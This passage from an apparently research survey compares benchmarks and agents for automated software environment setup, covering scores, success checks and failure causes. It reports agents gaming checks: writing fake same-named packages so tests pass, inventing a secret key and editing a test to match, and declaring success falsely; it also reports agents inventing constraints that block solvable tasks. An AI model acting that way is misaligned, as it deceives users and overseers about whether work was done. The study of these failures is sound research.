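The check tests one behaviour strictly but covers only a small part of the project. A single test may never touch the database or the web frontend, so these could be broken without affecting the result. The agent also writes the test itself after seeing the correct fix. In principle, it could write a script that only searches the source code for a line from the fix. That script would fail before the fix is applied and pass afterwards, without running the project.

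Multi-Docker-Eval's scores also combine two skills, building an environment and writing a test script. Across the ten models in SWE-Builder, about 31% of all attempts failed because the test script was missing, would not run or did not reproduce the bug. About 39% failed because the Docker image did not build or lacked a dependency. The best model's 37.7% therefore understates how often it could have built an environment for tests that somebody else had written.

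*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) avoids both problems by using the developers' tests. Its team took 103 tasks in ten languages from existing issue-fixing benchmarks, each with human-written setup instructions. They first confirmed that these instructions worked and recorded which tests went from failing to passing. An automatic setup succeeds only if exactly the same tests go from failing to passing. This standard is strict, but it can only be applied to repositories that someone has already set up by hand.

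SetupBench's commands don't have a single place in this order. Li and colleagues say they test what a user would want to do with the repository, which goes beyond running its tests. Each command gives a clear result, but how much that result proves depends on what the command's author thought to check.

### What a passing test can still hide

A project's tests may all pass without checking everything the setup was for. *SetupX* also requires the commands in the project's documentation to run, such as an example script or a command-line tool. One language model acts as a prosecutor and examines the container for faults. Another acts as a judge and runs one or two commands to test each accusation, dismissing failures that stem from outside causes or optional packages. This method covers more than a test suite does and can be used on projects with few or no tests, but the final decision again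 depends on a language model's judgement.

Agents can also make tests pass without installing what the project needs. Matter built four small repositories that each required a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server. The agents in Repo2Run and SetupX usually wrote a substitute with the same name, which let the tests pass without the real package's functions. Both systems still recorded a success in most cases. In the controlled SetupX runs, the agent wrote a substitute in all 16 cases where the prompt had no rule against it, and in 15 of the 24 cases where the prompt had one.

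These repositories were designed to be impossible to set up, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents invent packages when the real ones are available. Matter also removed components from three ordinary benchmark repositories, and SetupX restored the correct versions, which were available in public sources. A benchmark could still reward invented packages if its check relies only on tests and some of its repositories depend on something that has disappeared or was never public.

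### EnvBench's preinstalled tools and filters

EnvBench has by far the most repositories of the six benchmarks and the lowest score, even though its agents start with many tools installed. The Python image contains Python 3.8 to 3.13, a program for switching between those versions, and the package managers Poetry, uv, pipenv and conda. The Java and Kotlin image contains Java 11, a tool for installing other Java versions, Maven, Gradle, Node and the Android development kit. Eliseeva and colleagues preinstalled standard tools to save time and to give every agent the same starting system. They included the Android kit because every approach they tried had struggled to install it.

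EnvBench scores therefore leave out much of the work of setting up language runtimes and tools on an empty machine, though many developers' computers already have tools like these. The agent still has to choose the right version, install the project's packages and find any system libraries they need.

The choice of repositories matters more. Eliseeva and colleagues started with active projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 code changes, ten contributors, ten issues and ten stars (users' bookmarks), and a change in 2024 or later. They then removed most of them:

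| Repositories remaining | Python | Java and Kotlin |
|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 2,590 | 1,688 |
| With files for exactly one supported dependency manager or build tool | 743 | 1,487 |
| Without Docker files | 391 | 977 |
| Not solved by the fixed script | 329 | 665 |

The largest cut for Python removed repositories whose top folder had no configuration files for pip or Poetry, or had files for several package managers. One aim was to avoid repositories that hold several separate projects, because their correct setup is hard to define. This filter removed 71% of the Python repositories but only 12% of the Java and Kotlin ones. Projects that combine several package managers are likely harder to set up, so excluding them probably makes the benchmark easier.

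The next filter removed any repository with Docker files. Running Docker inside EnvBench's containers is difficult, and a Dockerfile may already contain the whole setup procedure. Some of the removed projects would therefore have been easy to set up, but others probably use Docker because they need a database or several services.

The last filter made the benchmark harder by removing the repositories that the fixed script had solved, 62 in Python and 309 in Java and Kotlin. Eliseeva and colleagues also removed three Java or Kotlin repositories they could not process.

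### Putting the easy repositories back

The best agent on the full benchmark, GPT-4o with the ability to run commands, set up 22 of 329 Python repositories, or 6.69%. The benchmark leaves out 62 easy repositories that a fixed script can set up, but a person's own projects would include some like these. If the agent could also set up all 62, it would succeed on 84 of 391 repositories, or 21.5%.

For Java and Kotlin, it set up 196 of 665 repositories, or 29.47%. Counting the 309 easy repositories as successes raises this to 505 of 974, or 51.8%. The filter therefore cut the apparent success rate by more than two thirds for Python and by more than two fifths for Java and Kotlin.

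The agent might not solve every repository that the fixed script can. In 228 of the remaining Python repositories, the agent's script and the fixed script both finished without an error. The agent's script left fewer missing imports than the fixed script in 71 of these and more in 38. Running the fixed script first, and the agent only where it fails, would achieve the 21.5% and 51.8% even if the agent can't solve every repository that the fixed script can.

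The check also lowers the Python score. Two members of the EnvBench team with professional Python experience wrote setup scripts for 30 randomly chosen repositories. All 30 scripts finished without an error, but only 20 of the environments (66.7%) passed. Some of the other 10 repositories contained code that relied on obsolete packages, such as a Python 2 module in a Python 3 project. Others located their imports at run time, which pyright cannot follow. Two repositories, skrub and duckdb_engine, each failed because of a single unresolved import.

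On the same 30 repositories, the best automatic result was 3 successes (10.0%), reached both by GPT-4o writing a script in a single reply and by the command-running agent with GPT-4o-mini. The same agent with GPT-4o had the best success rate on the full benchmark, 6.69%, but solved none of the 30. At that rate it would be expected to solve about two, so zero may be due to chance.

The experts' result suggests that about two thirds is the most anyone could score on this Python set, although with 30 repositories the true limit could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. Two thirds of 329 is about 219, and the agent's 22 successes are 10% of that. With the easy repositories included, it would have 84 out of about 281, or 30%. Even on this count, the 2024 agent was far behind the experts, although they were checking their own metric and knew it well.

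### How the other benchmarks choose repositories

Most of the other benchmarks select for qualities that make setup easier. Installamatic's repositories all have at least 1,000 stars and a test folder. Eliseeva and colleagues suspect that such popular projects have better documentation, which would help explain why the Installamatic agent set up at most 4.9% of the Python repositories in EnvBench. However, the agent also had no chance to repair its scripts there.

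ExecutionAgent's projects are even more popular, with a median of about 45,000 stars. Bouzenia and Pradel needed public CI results to compare against, so every project's tests had already run automatically somewhere. In 33 of the 50 projects, the repository contains both build and test scripts that the agent can read. The researchers warn that results could differ on less well-known or poorly documented projects.

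Repo2Run includes only Python repositories that were created in 2024 and have more than 100 stars and at least one test. Hu and colleagues chose recent repositories to keep them out of the models' training data, but as a result, none of them needs a ten-year-old version of Python. They write that the benchmark accurately represents the current distribution of Python repositories. This claim seems too strong, since the benchmark contains only new projects with tests, and 64% of them concern artificial intelligence or machine learning.

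Setup benchmarks also select their repositories. EnvBench favors projects that are harder to build, whereas issue-fixing benchmarks lose the hardest ones. An agent's 6.69% on EnvBench and its score in a ready-made container therefore come from different groups of projects, and the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder setup is than code repair.

Multi-Docker-Eval limits its projects to those with 1,000 to 1,500 stars and a size of at most 100 megabytes. It keeps the 67 tasks whose environment a simple standard command can configure, and labels them as easy. Averaged across models, SWE-Builder solved 39.1% of the easy tasks and 28.4% of the others. Most attempts at the easy tasks still failed, partly because the agent also had to write a working test.

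## How often agents succeed, and where they still fail

Scores on several of these benchmarks have risen a good deal since the first results. Li and colleagues ran HerAgent on four of them with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. They gave it three independent attempts at each repository and counted the repository as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's check. The last column of the table gives these rates.

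| Benchmark | Earlier agent | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetupBench, 54 repository tasks | 46.3% (OpenHands, GPT-4.1) | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| Installamatic, 40 repositories | 52.0% (Installamatic, GPT-4o-mini) | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Repo2Run, 420 repositories | 86.0% (Repo2Run, GPT-4o) | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| ExecutionAgent, 50 projects | 66.0% (ExecutionAgent, GPT-4o-mini) | 70.0% | 80.0% |

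With GPT-5.4, an attempt took 14 to 21 minutes on average, and the model cost 18 to 45 cents per task. The rise from the first column of results to the last has more than one cause, because the control program, the model and sometimes the number of attempts differ between them.

### How HerAgent works

HerAgent first uses read-only commands to look for build files and test frameworks in the repository. The language model then writes the whole setup as a sequence of blocks. Each block is a group of commands that serve one purpose, such as installing the language runtime, and includes a small check. For example, the check for the test tools may run pytest to list the tests it can find.

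HerAgent runs the blocks in order. If a block and its check both succeed, it saves the container as an image. If either fails, it tries fixes in the running container, updates the block's script with any fix that works, and reruns the block from the last saved image. If no fix works, the model looks for an earlier block that could have caused the fault. HerAgent then restores the image from before that block, repairs the block and replays everything after it, as in the DataHub example. It gives up on an attempt after 20 repairs.

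These rollbacks are rare. Li and colleagues count 20 cases across the four benchmarks, of which 14 ended in a working environment.

### One attempt and three attempts

An agent's reported success rate can depend heavily on whether its developers require at least one attempt to succeed or all of them. Suppose an agent has a probability p of setting up a repository in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)³, and the chance that all three succeed is p³. If p is 0.7, these are 97% and 34%.

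HerAgent's results with GPT-5.4 show a similar spread:

| Benchmark | Single-run rates | At least one success | Three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetupBench | 68.5%, 75.9%, 74.1% | 49 of 54 (90.7%) | 25 of 54 (46.3%) |
| Installamatic | 75.0%, 75.0%, 90.0% | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 22 of 40 (55.0%) |
| Repo2Run | 75.2%, 86.0%, 85.7% | 395 of 420 (94.0%) | 257 of 420 (61.2%) |
| ExecutionAgent | 68.0%, 64.0%, 70.0% | 40 of 50 (80.0%) | 23 of 50 (46.0%) |

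On SetupBench, HerAgent failed all three attempts on only five tasks, but on another 24 it succeeded only once or twice. It could evidently do the setup for those tasks, but not reliably.

A person who asks an agent to set up a project once should expect it to succeed at close to the single-run rate. The any-of-three rate is relevant to someone who can run several attempts and tell which of them worked. The benchmark uses a hidden check to do this. A developer can use a good test suite as a fair substitute, but the agent's own claim of success isn't enough.

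The three rounds may not have run under equal conditions. With GPT-4o on Repo2Run, the success rate was 56.9% in the first round, 76.7% in the second and 78.1% in the third. A jump of 20 points on 420 repositories is too large to be chance, so something outside the agent, such as a network fault, may have lowered the first round's rate.

### Program, model and repeated attempts

SetupBench results can be used to estimate how much the control program, the model and repeated attempts each contribute to the success rate. OpenHands with GPT-4.1 set up 25 of the 54 repositories, or 46.3%, presumably with one attempt at each. HerAgent, a different control program, averaged 58.6% over three single runs with the same model, a gain of about 12 points. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 raised HerAgent's average to 72.8%, a further 14 points. Counting the best of three attempts instead of the average added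 about 18 points, bringing the rate to 90.7%.

The sizes depend somewhat on the order of the steps. With GPT-4.1, the extra attempts add only 12 points, which leaves 20 for the change of model. Either way, the jump from 46.3% to 70.4% overstates the effect of the control program, because about half of it comes from the extra attempts. HerAgent's worst run with GPT-4.1 solved 26 repositories, one more than OpenHands. HerAgent also starts from an image with build tools, Git and download programs installed, whereas SetupBench describes its starting point as a bare Linux system. Part of the control program's 12 points may therefore come from those tools.

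On Installamatic's benchmark, by contrast, the table understates the improvement, which is about 40 points per attempt rather than 33. The older agent's 52.0% counts any success in ten attempts, but it succeeded in only 28.8% of individual attempts. HerAgent, also using GPT-4o-mini, averaged 69.2% per attempt.

Repo2Run and ExecutionAgent each had three attempts, as HerAgent did, and HerAgent did only slightly better. It scored 1.1 points higher than Repo2Run on the first benchmark and 4 points higher than ExecutionAgent on the second. The second gap may be understated. Li and colleagues say a run on ExecutionAgent's projects succeeds only if the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests match the expected ones, while ExecutionAgent's 66% required only that the tests run.

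Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare program and model more cleanly in *EnvPilot*. EnvPilot is the bug-fixing agent SWE-agent, adapted to do setup and given a memory of 667 problems from earlier setup attempts. Each entry describes a problem, explains its cause and gives the command that fixed it. One records that Rust's build tool failed because a system library was missing, and that `apk add libgcc` installed it. Before setting up a new project, EnvPilot reads its files, has the model predict what might go wrong, and retrieves the ten most relevant entries.

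Chen and colleagues tested it on 112 snapshots of popular projects in nine languages, none of them from repositories that had contributed to the memory. An environment passed if the tests ran to the end, whether or not they succeeded. A language model judged this and agreed with human experts on 98% of 460 attempts.

| | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, adapted | 24.1% | 62.5% |
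| EnvPilot | 46.4% | 75.0% |

These are single-run rates, and Chen and colleagues report the median of three runs for both programs. Adding the memory raised the rate by 22 points with the weaker model and 12.5 with the stronger one. Switching to the stronger model raised it by 38 points without the memory and 29 with it. On these projects, the model therefore mattered more than the program.

SetupX, however, scored 92% with both Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about ten times as much. Its developers conclude that the program's design matters more than the model at this level. But a stronger model could have gained only eight more repositories, and some of those may have been impossible to set up, so the result is weak evidence about harder projects.

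Chen and colleagues also reran ExecutionAgent on the 50 projects from its original evaluation, using GPT-4o-mini, the same model its developers had used. It succeeded on 18% of them, compared with the published 66%. The rerun allowed one attempt instead of three and used a different judge, and other settings may have differed too. A published success rate may therefore not hold in another team's test, even with the same agent, model and projects.

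### Specialised setup agents and general coding agents

Most people who use coding agents use a general-purpose one, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, rather than a program built for setup. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* compares the two kinds on 200 Python repositories, half of them from EnvBench. Every agent used the July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and was limited to 100 model calls and two hours per repository.

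This work introduces Graph2Env, a specialised agent that keeps a graph of everything the project needs, including packages, system libraries and services. The graph records which requirements depend on others and which ones the agent has already met. An ordinary program builds the first version of the graph from the project's files and turns it into an install script. The agent then runs the script, corrects the graph when something fails, and replays the script in a fresh container.

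The researchers rebuilt each agent's environment from its Dockerfile or recorded commands. They checked whether the image built and whether pytest could load and list all the tests, then ran the tests and compared the number that passed with the number found in a reference environment.

| Agent | Images that built, of 200 | Tests load | Average share of tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Env | 180 | 81.0% | 59.3% |
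| Claude Code | 171 | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| SetupX | 126 | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| SWE-agent | 111 | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| RAT | 159 | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Repo2Run | 147 | 42.5% | 34.7% |

Claude Code came second, ahead of three specialised agents. Repo2Run scored 42.5%, about half the 86.0% it reached on its own benchmark with an older model. The gap is probably due in large part to this collection being weighted towards repositories that need more than routine installation.

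The last column probably understates how good the environments are. It divides by all the tests the reference environment could list, and some may fail even in a perfect environment because of bugs in the project. Still, the drop from 81.0% to 59.3% shows that many environments can load the tests but cannot run all of them successfully.

Graph2Env succeeded on 19 more repositories than Claude Code, perhaps largely because it always tested its recorded steps from a clean start. Claude Code stopped once the tests loaded in the container it had been changing, and 22 of its 57 failures were Dockerfiles that didn't build, compared with one for Graph2Env. A user could ask a general agent to test its steps from a clean start too.

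A stronger model also closes much of the gap. To find the reference number of tests, the researchers had used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, with up to three attempts per repository and a script that reported any remaining errors. The sessions they kept took a median of seven minutes and cost a median of $1.05. The collection contains only repositories where this succeeded, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for Opus 5. But it shows that Claude Code can succeed on the repositories where it failed with the cheaper model if it has a better model and a reliable check for errors.

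*SetupX* reports a different ranking on 100 Python repositories from EnvBench. All agents used Qwen3.5-Plus, and the prosecutor and judge described earlier examined each finished container. SetupX's containers passed for 92% of the repositories, Claude Code's for 73% and ExecutionAgent's for 59%. SetupX draws on a store of fixes from earlier projects, with everything about the 100 test repositories removed. Without the store, its pass rate was still 82%.

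SetupX beat Claude Code by 19 points in one test and lost to it by 19 points in the other. The tests used different models and repositories, but the difference in required output probably matters most. SetupX works in a live container and writes no Dockerfile. Its own developers judged that container, whereas the Graph2Env team replayed the recorded commands on a fresh copy, and only 126 of the 200 images built. SetupX might therefore be a better choice for someone who wants to start working in the container straight away than for someone who needs to rebuild the environment on another machine.

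*EnvAgent* reports the worst result for general agents. Across the same four models, its specialised agent built an average of 43.5 working environments out of 54, while Codex and Claude Code averaged 23.5. On a 100-point score that also counts whether each environment has the right structure, configuration and functions, the specialised agent averaged 62.0 and the general agents 24.2. The specialised agent used two to ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), so some of its advantage may come from the extra work rather than from its design.

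In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own agent won. They knew their program well and often chose the repositories and the success check. The results are some evidence that a program designed for setup can help, especially with a weak model, but they don't support a general ranking. Claude Code came second in the Graph2Env results, which suggests that a good general agent is already competitive.

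### Multi-Docker-Eval with newer models

Agents succeed less often when a task requires more than getting one ordinary repository to the point where its tests can run. All the scores below come from models older than the leading ones of December 2026, which would probably do better.

Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Forking*, tested four agents on all 334 tasks of Multi-Docker-Eval, where the agent must also write a script that runs the fail-to-pass tests for an issue. Their own agent, SpecBuild, plans two to five ways to set up the project, for example with different base images, and tries them at the same time. While a slow command runs, it also predicts how the command might fail and tests a repair in a separate copy. It returns the first environment that one of its branches marks as ready.

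| Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | 11.1% | 14.7% | 23.4% |
| SWE-Builder | 18.0% | 21.6% | 32.3% |
| MEnvAgent | 24.5% | 26.7% | 46.4% |
| SpecBuild | 30.8% | 38.0% | 58.4% |

The best score, 58.4%, is well above the 37.7% that SWE-Builder reached with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the benchmark's first results. But in the new test, SWE-Builder scored only 32.3% with GPT-5.5, a much newer model. The two teams probably used different time limits or settings, so the rise from 37.7% to 58.4% is only a rough measure of progress. Within the new test, scores varied widely with both the model and the program. SpecBuild scored about 28 points higher with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 35 points higher than RepoLaunch when both used GPT-5.5.

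Extra attempts helped much less in this test than they did for HerAgent. Shi and colleagues ran five independent copies of a basic agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept the first environment that any copy declared ready, which raised success from 22.2% to 24.8%. Three attempts raised HerAgent's success on SetupBench by 18 points, but there a hidden check picked out any attempt that had worked. Here the agents had to judge their own work, and the first to finish was sometimes wrong. Even with GPT-5.5, only 195 of the about 250 environments that SpecBuild submitted passed, so roughly one in five was wrong.

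SpecBuild took 21 minutes and cost $3.12 per task with GPT-5.5. MEnvAgent, which adapts environments from projects it has already solved, took 27 minutes and cost $0.98. All the agents had more trouble with C++, Java and Rust than with languages such as Go, where nearly every project uses the same build tool.

### Several repositories at once

Some software works only as a combination of projects, such as a server and its client, or a program and its plugins. SetupX created 22 scenarios of this kind and rated the results by hand as full, mostly complete, partial or shallow. A full rating required every repository to be properly installed, with importable modules, discoverable tests and consistent dependencies.

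SetupX and Qwen Code, a general coding agent, both used Qwen3.5-Plus. Each got a full or mostly complete rating on 17 of the 22 scenarios, but SetupX got six full ratings and Qwen Code got one. Qwen Code could often start the services and connect the parts but left a step unfinished, such as installing pytest. SetupX fully set up only about a quarter of the scenarios, compared with 92% of the single repositories, although the two sets of ratings use different rules.

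### Old research software on a bare machine

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software published with research papers between 2008 and 2025. Its 51 tasks cover machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing. For each task, the agent receives the paper, the code and a newly started virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent may not use Docker. In 22 tasks it needs a working graphics processor (GPU) and has to install the drivers, and in five it has to compile and start a version of the Linux kernel.

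A hidden check runs a short version of an experiment from the paper, such as a few steps of training, and looks for the expected output. To confirm that every task is possible, the researchers wrote a setup script for each one that passes the check. All the models ran in OpenHands, with a time limit of 10 to 60 minutes depending on the task.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 51 | Failures where the agent stopped by itself |
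|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 (51.0%) | 12 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 (47.1%) | 5 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 (27.5%) | 15 of 37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 (11.8%) | 28 of 45 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 (7.8%) | 42 of 47 |

All five models failed the same nineteen tasks. In their other failures, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of time or steps, so they might have scored higher with more of either.

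In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the attempt itself, and in 60 of these it reported success. GPT-5.3-Codex did this with AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It tested the method's small library on a toy example, recorded a success and stopped. The hidden check then ran the paper's own training script, which failed because a package the toy example didn't use was missing. The instructions asked only for "a simple test", which may have encouraged weak checks. But a researcher trying to repeat the experiment would have hit the same error.

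The oldest projects were not clearly harder. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4 of the 10 oldest and 22 of the other 41, and with so few old projects the gap could easily be chance. It got SILT, a data store from 2011, to compile against a modern library that had dropped some of the functions SILT uses. It wrote a 52-line file that recreated the missing functions and edited eight other source files. GPT-5.4-Mini tried simpler substitutions, stopped, and correctly reported that the setup was only partly done.

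### Graphics processors and distributed execution

Recent machine-learning code is also hard to set up because its packages must match the GPU and its drivers as well as each other. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 research repositories created since January 2024. The agents worked in a container with two GPUs and their drivers, but without machine-learning libraries or the tools for compiling GPU code. They could add files but not change the project's own code.

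Four combinations of agent and model took part: Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GLM-4.7, and an agent called NexAU with a version of DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers then ran a series of checks, leaving out any that didn't apply to a given project:

| Check | Projects it applies to | Success rates of the four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The installed library can see the GPU | 44 | 79.5% to 93.2% |
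| The project's program runs on an ordinary processor | 29 | 51.7% to 58.6% |
| It runs on one GPU | 43 | 41.9% to 48.8% |
| It runs across several GPUs | 32 | 34.4% to 37.5% |

Most agents could install a library that recognised the GPU, but fewer than half of the projects then ran on it. In Sapiens, a computer-vision project from Meta, the package mmcv seemed to be installed and could be imported, but it lacked compiled parts that the training program needed. Those parts have to be compiled for the exact versions of the GPU software and the machine-learning library. Two agents each built an environment of more than 11 gigabytes without solving this problem.

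The agents also had to report what worked. Codex left many uncertain entries blank and made 4 false statements across all the projects. The other three combinations made 16 to 20 each, nearly all of them claims that something would run when it didn't. Codex's success rates were close to the others', but its reports would have misled a user less often.

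## Why setup attempts fail

Several research groups have examined agents' commands and error messages to find out which step of a failed attempt went wrong, since a success rate doesn't show this. In the most detailed of these studies, nearly two thirds of the failures came from missing or incompatible packages.

### Missing and conflicting dependencies

Li and colleagues collected 1,019 failure records from HerAgent's runs on four benchmarks. They removed 115 with outside causes, such as network faults, missing credentials or a full disk, which left 904. GPT-5.4 summarised the evidence in each record and suggested a cause. Two researchers then independently examined every case, including its commands and logs, and assigned it one main cause.

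The researchers chose the same cause for 69.96% of the records. Two people who assigned causes at random, but used each category as often as these two did, would agree on 24.66%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.6996 − 0.2466) ÷ (1 − 0.2466) = 0.601.

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. At 0.601 the labels are usable but rough, since the raters at first disagreed about three records in ten and settled those by discussion. These are the final shares:

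| Main cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete dependencies | 45.6% | The pandas build could not find mesonpy |
| Dependency conflict | 17.5% | A banking project required incompatible versions of Flask |
| Error in a script the agent wrote | 12.5% | A script for the automation tool Ansible contained the invalid Python line `. = Path(sys.argv[1])` |
| Wrong way of checking the project | 12.5% | The test runner tried to run an unfilled template as code |
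| Missing system tool or library | 6.3% | Auralis needed PortAudio |
| Wrong version of a runtime or build tool | 4.6% | Cargo 1.75.0 was too old for Deno |
| Incomplete test setup | 1.0% | Tests in kronfluence, a machine-learning library, needed a variable called `LOCAL_RANK`, which nothing had set |

HerAgent's setup attempts failed more than twice as often from incomplete dependencies as from version conflicts. Another quarter of the failures came from HerAgent's own scripts or its choice of check, and in some of those cases the environment may have been set up correctly.

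The shares mostly describe Python projects, because Li and colleagues' results imply 874 failed attempts, of which 594 were on Repo2Run's Python repositories. Compilers and system libraries could well account for more failures in other languages. About 60% of the failed attempts used models older than GPT-5.4. Some attempts probably contributed more than one record, since there are more records than failed attempts.

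Arora and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran OpenHands on SetupBench. The agent tended to leave out development tools, the programs a person needs to test and change a project. Installamatic made the same mistake when it installed FastAPI without pytest.

### Failures during and after the build

For Multi-Docker-Eval, Fu and colleagues counted image failures and test-script failures separately. These are averages over ten models in SWE-Builder, as shares of all attempts:

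| What went wrong | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The Docker image did not build | 36.09% |
| The test script was missing or would not run | 18.12% |
| The test passed before the fix, so it did not reproduce the bug | 12.70% |
| The image built, but a dependency turned out to be missing | 2.63% |

SWE-Builder tests its work before submitting it, so the 2.63% covers only the missing dependencies that got past its own check. The figure doesn't show that images that build are nearly always complete. ExecutionAgent, for comparison, could not run the tests of eight projects it had built.

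Stronger models wrote better test scripts but had almost as many failed builds as weaker ones, and models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, had more. Fu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models do not reason systematically about dependencies. SpecBuild with GPT-5.5 has since submitted an environment for about three quarters of the same tasks, so build failures have probably become rarer.

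As in Shi and colleagues' later test, success also depended heavily on the programming language, averaging 54.5% for Go and about 11% for Java.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKSMITH*, counted errors within attempts on the same benchmark. They took Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, and trained it on records of successful Docker builds to make a new model, DockSmith. Both models worked in a four-agent program of the same design as SWE-Builder. GPT-5.1 then read the attempts and labelled each error by the stage where it occurred:

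| Stage | Errors, original model | Errors, DockSmith |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the repository | 285 | 316 |
| Writing the Dockerfile | 1,434 | 765 |
| Writing the test script | 936 | 536 |
| Interpreting the results | 1,102 | 544 |
| Total | 3,757 | 2,161 |

These are individual mistakes, many of which the agents later corrected. The original model averaged nearly 12 per attempt and DockSmith nearly 7. Only 8% of the original model's errors occurred while it was reading the repository. Far more occurred while it was turning what it had read into a Dockerfile or diagnosing failed builds and tests. Typical diagnostic errors were blaming the project's code for a fault in the environment and suggesting a fix that had already failed. The error counts rely on one language model's judgement, but the benchmark's own check also shows a large improvement, with the original model solving 19.5% of tasks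 and DockSmith 39.7%.

### From diagnosis to repair

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) scored diagnosis and repair separately in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*. They built their benchmark, EnConda-Bench, from 323 repositories whose setup instructions people had checked. Two language models edited each README to plant two errors, and recorded the cause and correct fix for each error. One planted error was a claim that a project supports Python 3.6 when it needs 3.8 or later.

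To make sure that each error mattered, Kuang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write a setup script from the altered README. They avoided stronger models, which might silently correct the mistake. If the setup worked anyway, they discarded the error. After further checks by a model and by people, they split and combined the surviving errors to make 4,201 READMEs containing 9,471 errors in total.

The agent receives the repository, the altered README and a container with little more than Python and conda. It has to classify each error, describe it, propose a fix and return a shell script for the whole setup. GPT-4.1-mini compares the descriptions and fixes with the recorded answers. The benchmark then runs the script in a container and checks whether the project builds and its tests run. Kuang and colleagues don't score planning separately, but treat the success of the final script as a measure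 of planning and action together.

All the agents in this table used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Recall is the share of planted errors whose type the agent reported, and precision is the share of its reports that were right.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Correct description | Correct fix | Working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single reply | 37.1% | 80.6% | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
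| Installamatic | 41.9% | 75.3% | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| SWE-agent | 46.4% | 85.6% | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenHands | 48.0% | 87.5% | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 49.5% | 77.5% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

The agents reported most of the planted errors, but at least half of their reports were wrong. They recognised faulty commands more easily than faulty file paths, which are hard to spot without knowing how the repository is organised.

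OpenHands lost 18 points between describing an error and proposing the right fix. Repo2Run lost only 5, perhaps because it is designed to try each command and undo the ones that fail. Both agents then lost about 25 points between proposing the right fix and producing a working environment.

Much of that last drop may occur because the READMEs contain 2.25 errors on average, and one unrepaired error can be enough to stop the setup. If Repo2Run repairs each error independently with a probability of 0.473, it will repair both errors in a two-error README 0.473² = 22% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 22.9%. The same calculation gives 13% for OpenHands, slightly above its actual 10.6%. Kuang and colleagues also consider multiple errors a key reason for the low pass rates. They also saw agents propose the right fix but leave it out of the script, or break something else while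 applying it.

Planted errors are easier to study than natural ones because each has a known correction. In an ordinary repository, the README may be accurate but omit the version or library that causes the problem, as with the Node version in the DataHub example.

### Repeated and unnecessary steps

Arora and colleagues compared OpenHands' actions on SetupBench with the best route a person could take and found that 38% to 89% of the actions were unnecessary. Some extra actions are unavoidable, because an agent new to a project has to look around, while taking the best route requires already knowing the answer. But other studies describe attempts in which the agent kept going without making progress.

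One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is HighLine, a Ruby library for command-line programs. It depends on rugged, a package that contains C code and needs the build tools CMake and pkg-config and the OpenSSL development files. The original model discovered these requirements one failed build at a time. The first build failed because CMake was missing, and the next because pkg-config was missing. Twice the model went back to an older Dockerfile and lost packages it had already added. Near the end it tried to skip a failing test with an option that the test runner doesn't have. It made 37 errors and ran out of steps at 50, whereas DockSmith listed all the native packages at once and finished in 5 steps. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and the average difference is much smaller.

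Finding one missing package per failed build is slow but works as long as the agent keeps its earlier fixes. Cycling through the same fixes is worse. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that did this in a SetupBench task involving Prometheus, a monitoring program written in Go. The agent alternated between reinstalling Go, downloading packages, changing network and checksum settings, adding time limits and clearing locked files. Many of these attempts timed out or failed to download anything. About 42% of its setup commands ended in an error, fewer than a fifth of its attempts to recover from errors succeeded, and it checked nothing towards the end. No change of settings would have helped if the test machine's connection was at fault, but the agent never established whether its changes had any effect.

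Agents can also misjudge what the task allows. Arora and colleagues found that OpenHands sometimes invented constraints. This can make a solvable task impossible, for example if the agent wrongly concludes that it must keep the installed version of Python.

Some agents make the opposite mistake and ignore a real limit. Matter added a test to the chatbot framework nonebot2 that depended on a secret key, and left the key out of the repository. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then made one up and changed the test's expected signature to match. Matter also wrote a small setup agent with an explicit rule against substitutes and a clear way to stop and report a problem. With both in place, the agent did not cheat in any of 16 runs on impossible repositories. The same approach worked for Repo2Run and SetupX only after each was given a dedicated command for reporting the problem,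 and Repo2Run also needed a prompt that put less weight on passing tests. Some false successes therefore come from the design of the control program as well as from the model.

### The Apache Cassandra trace

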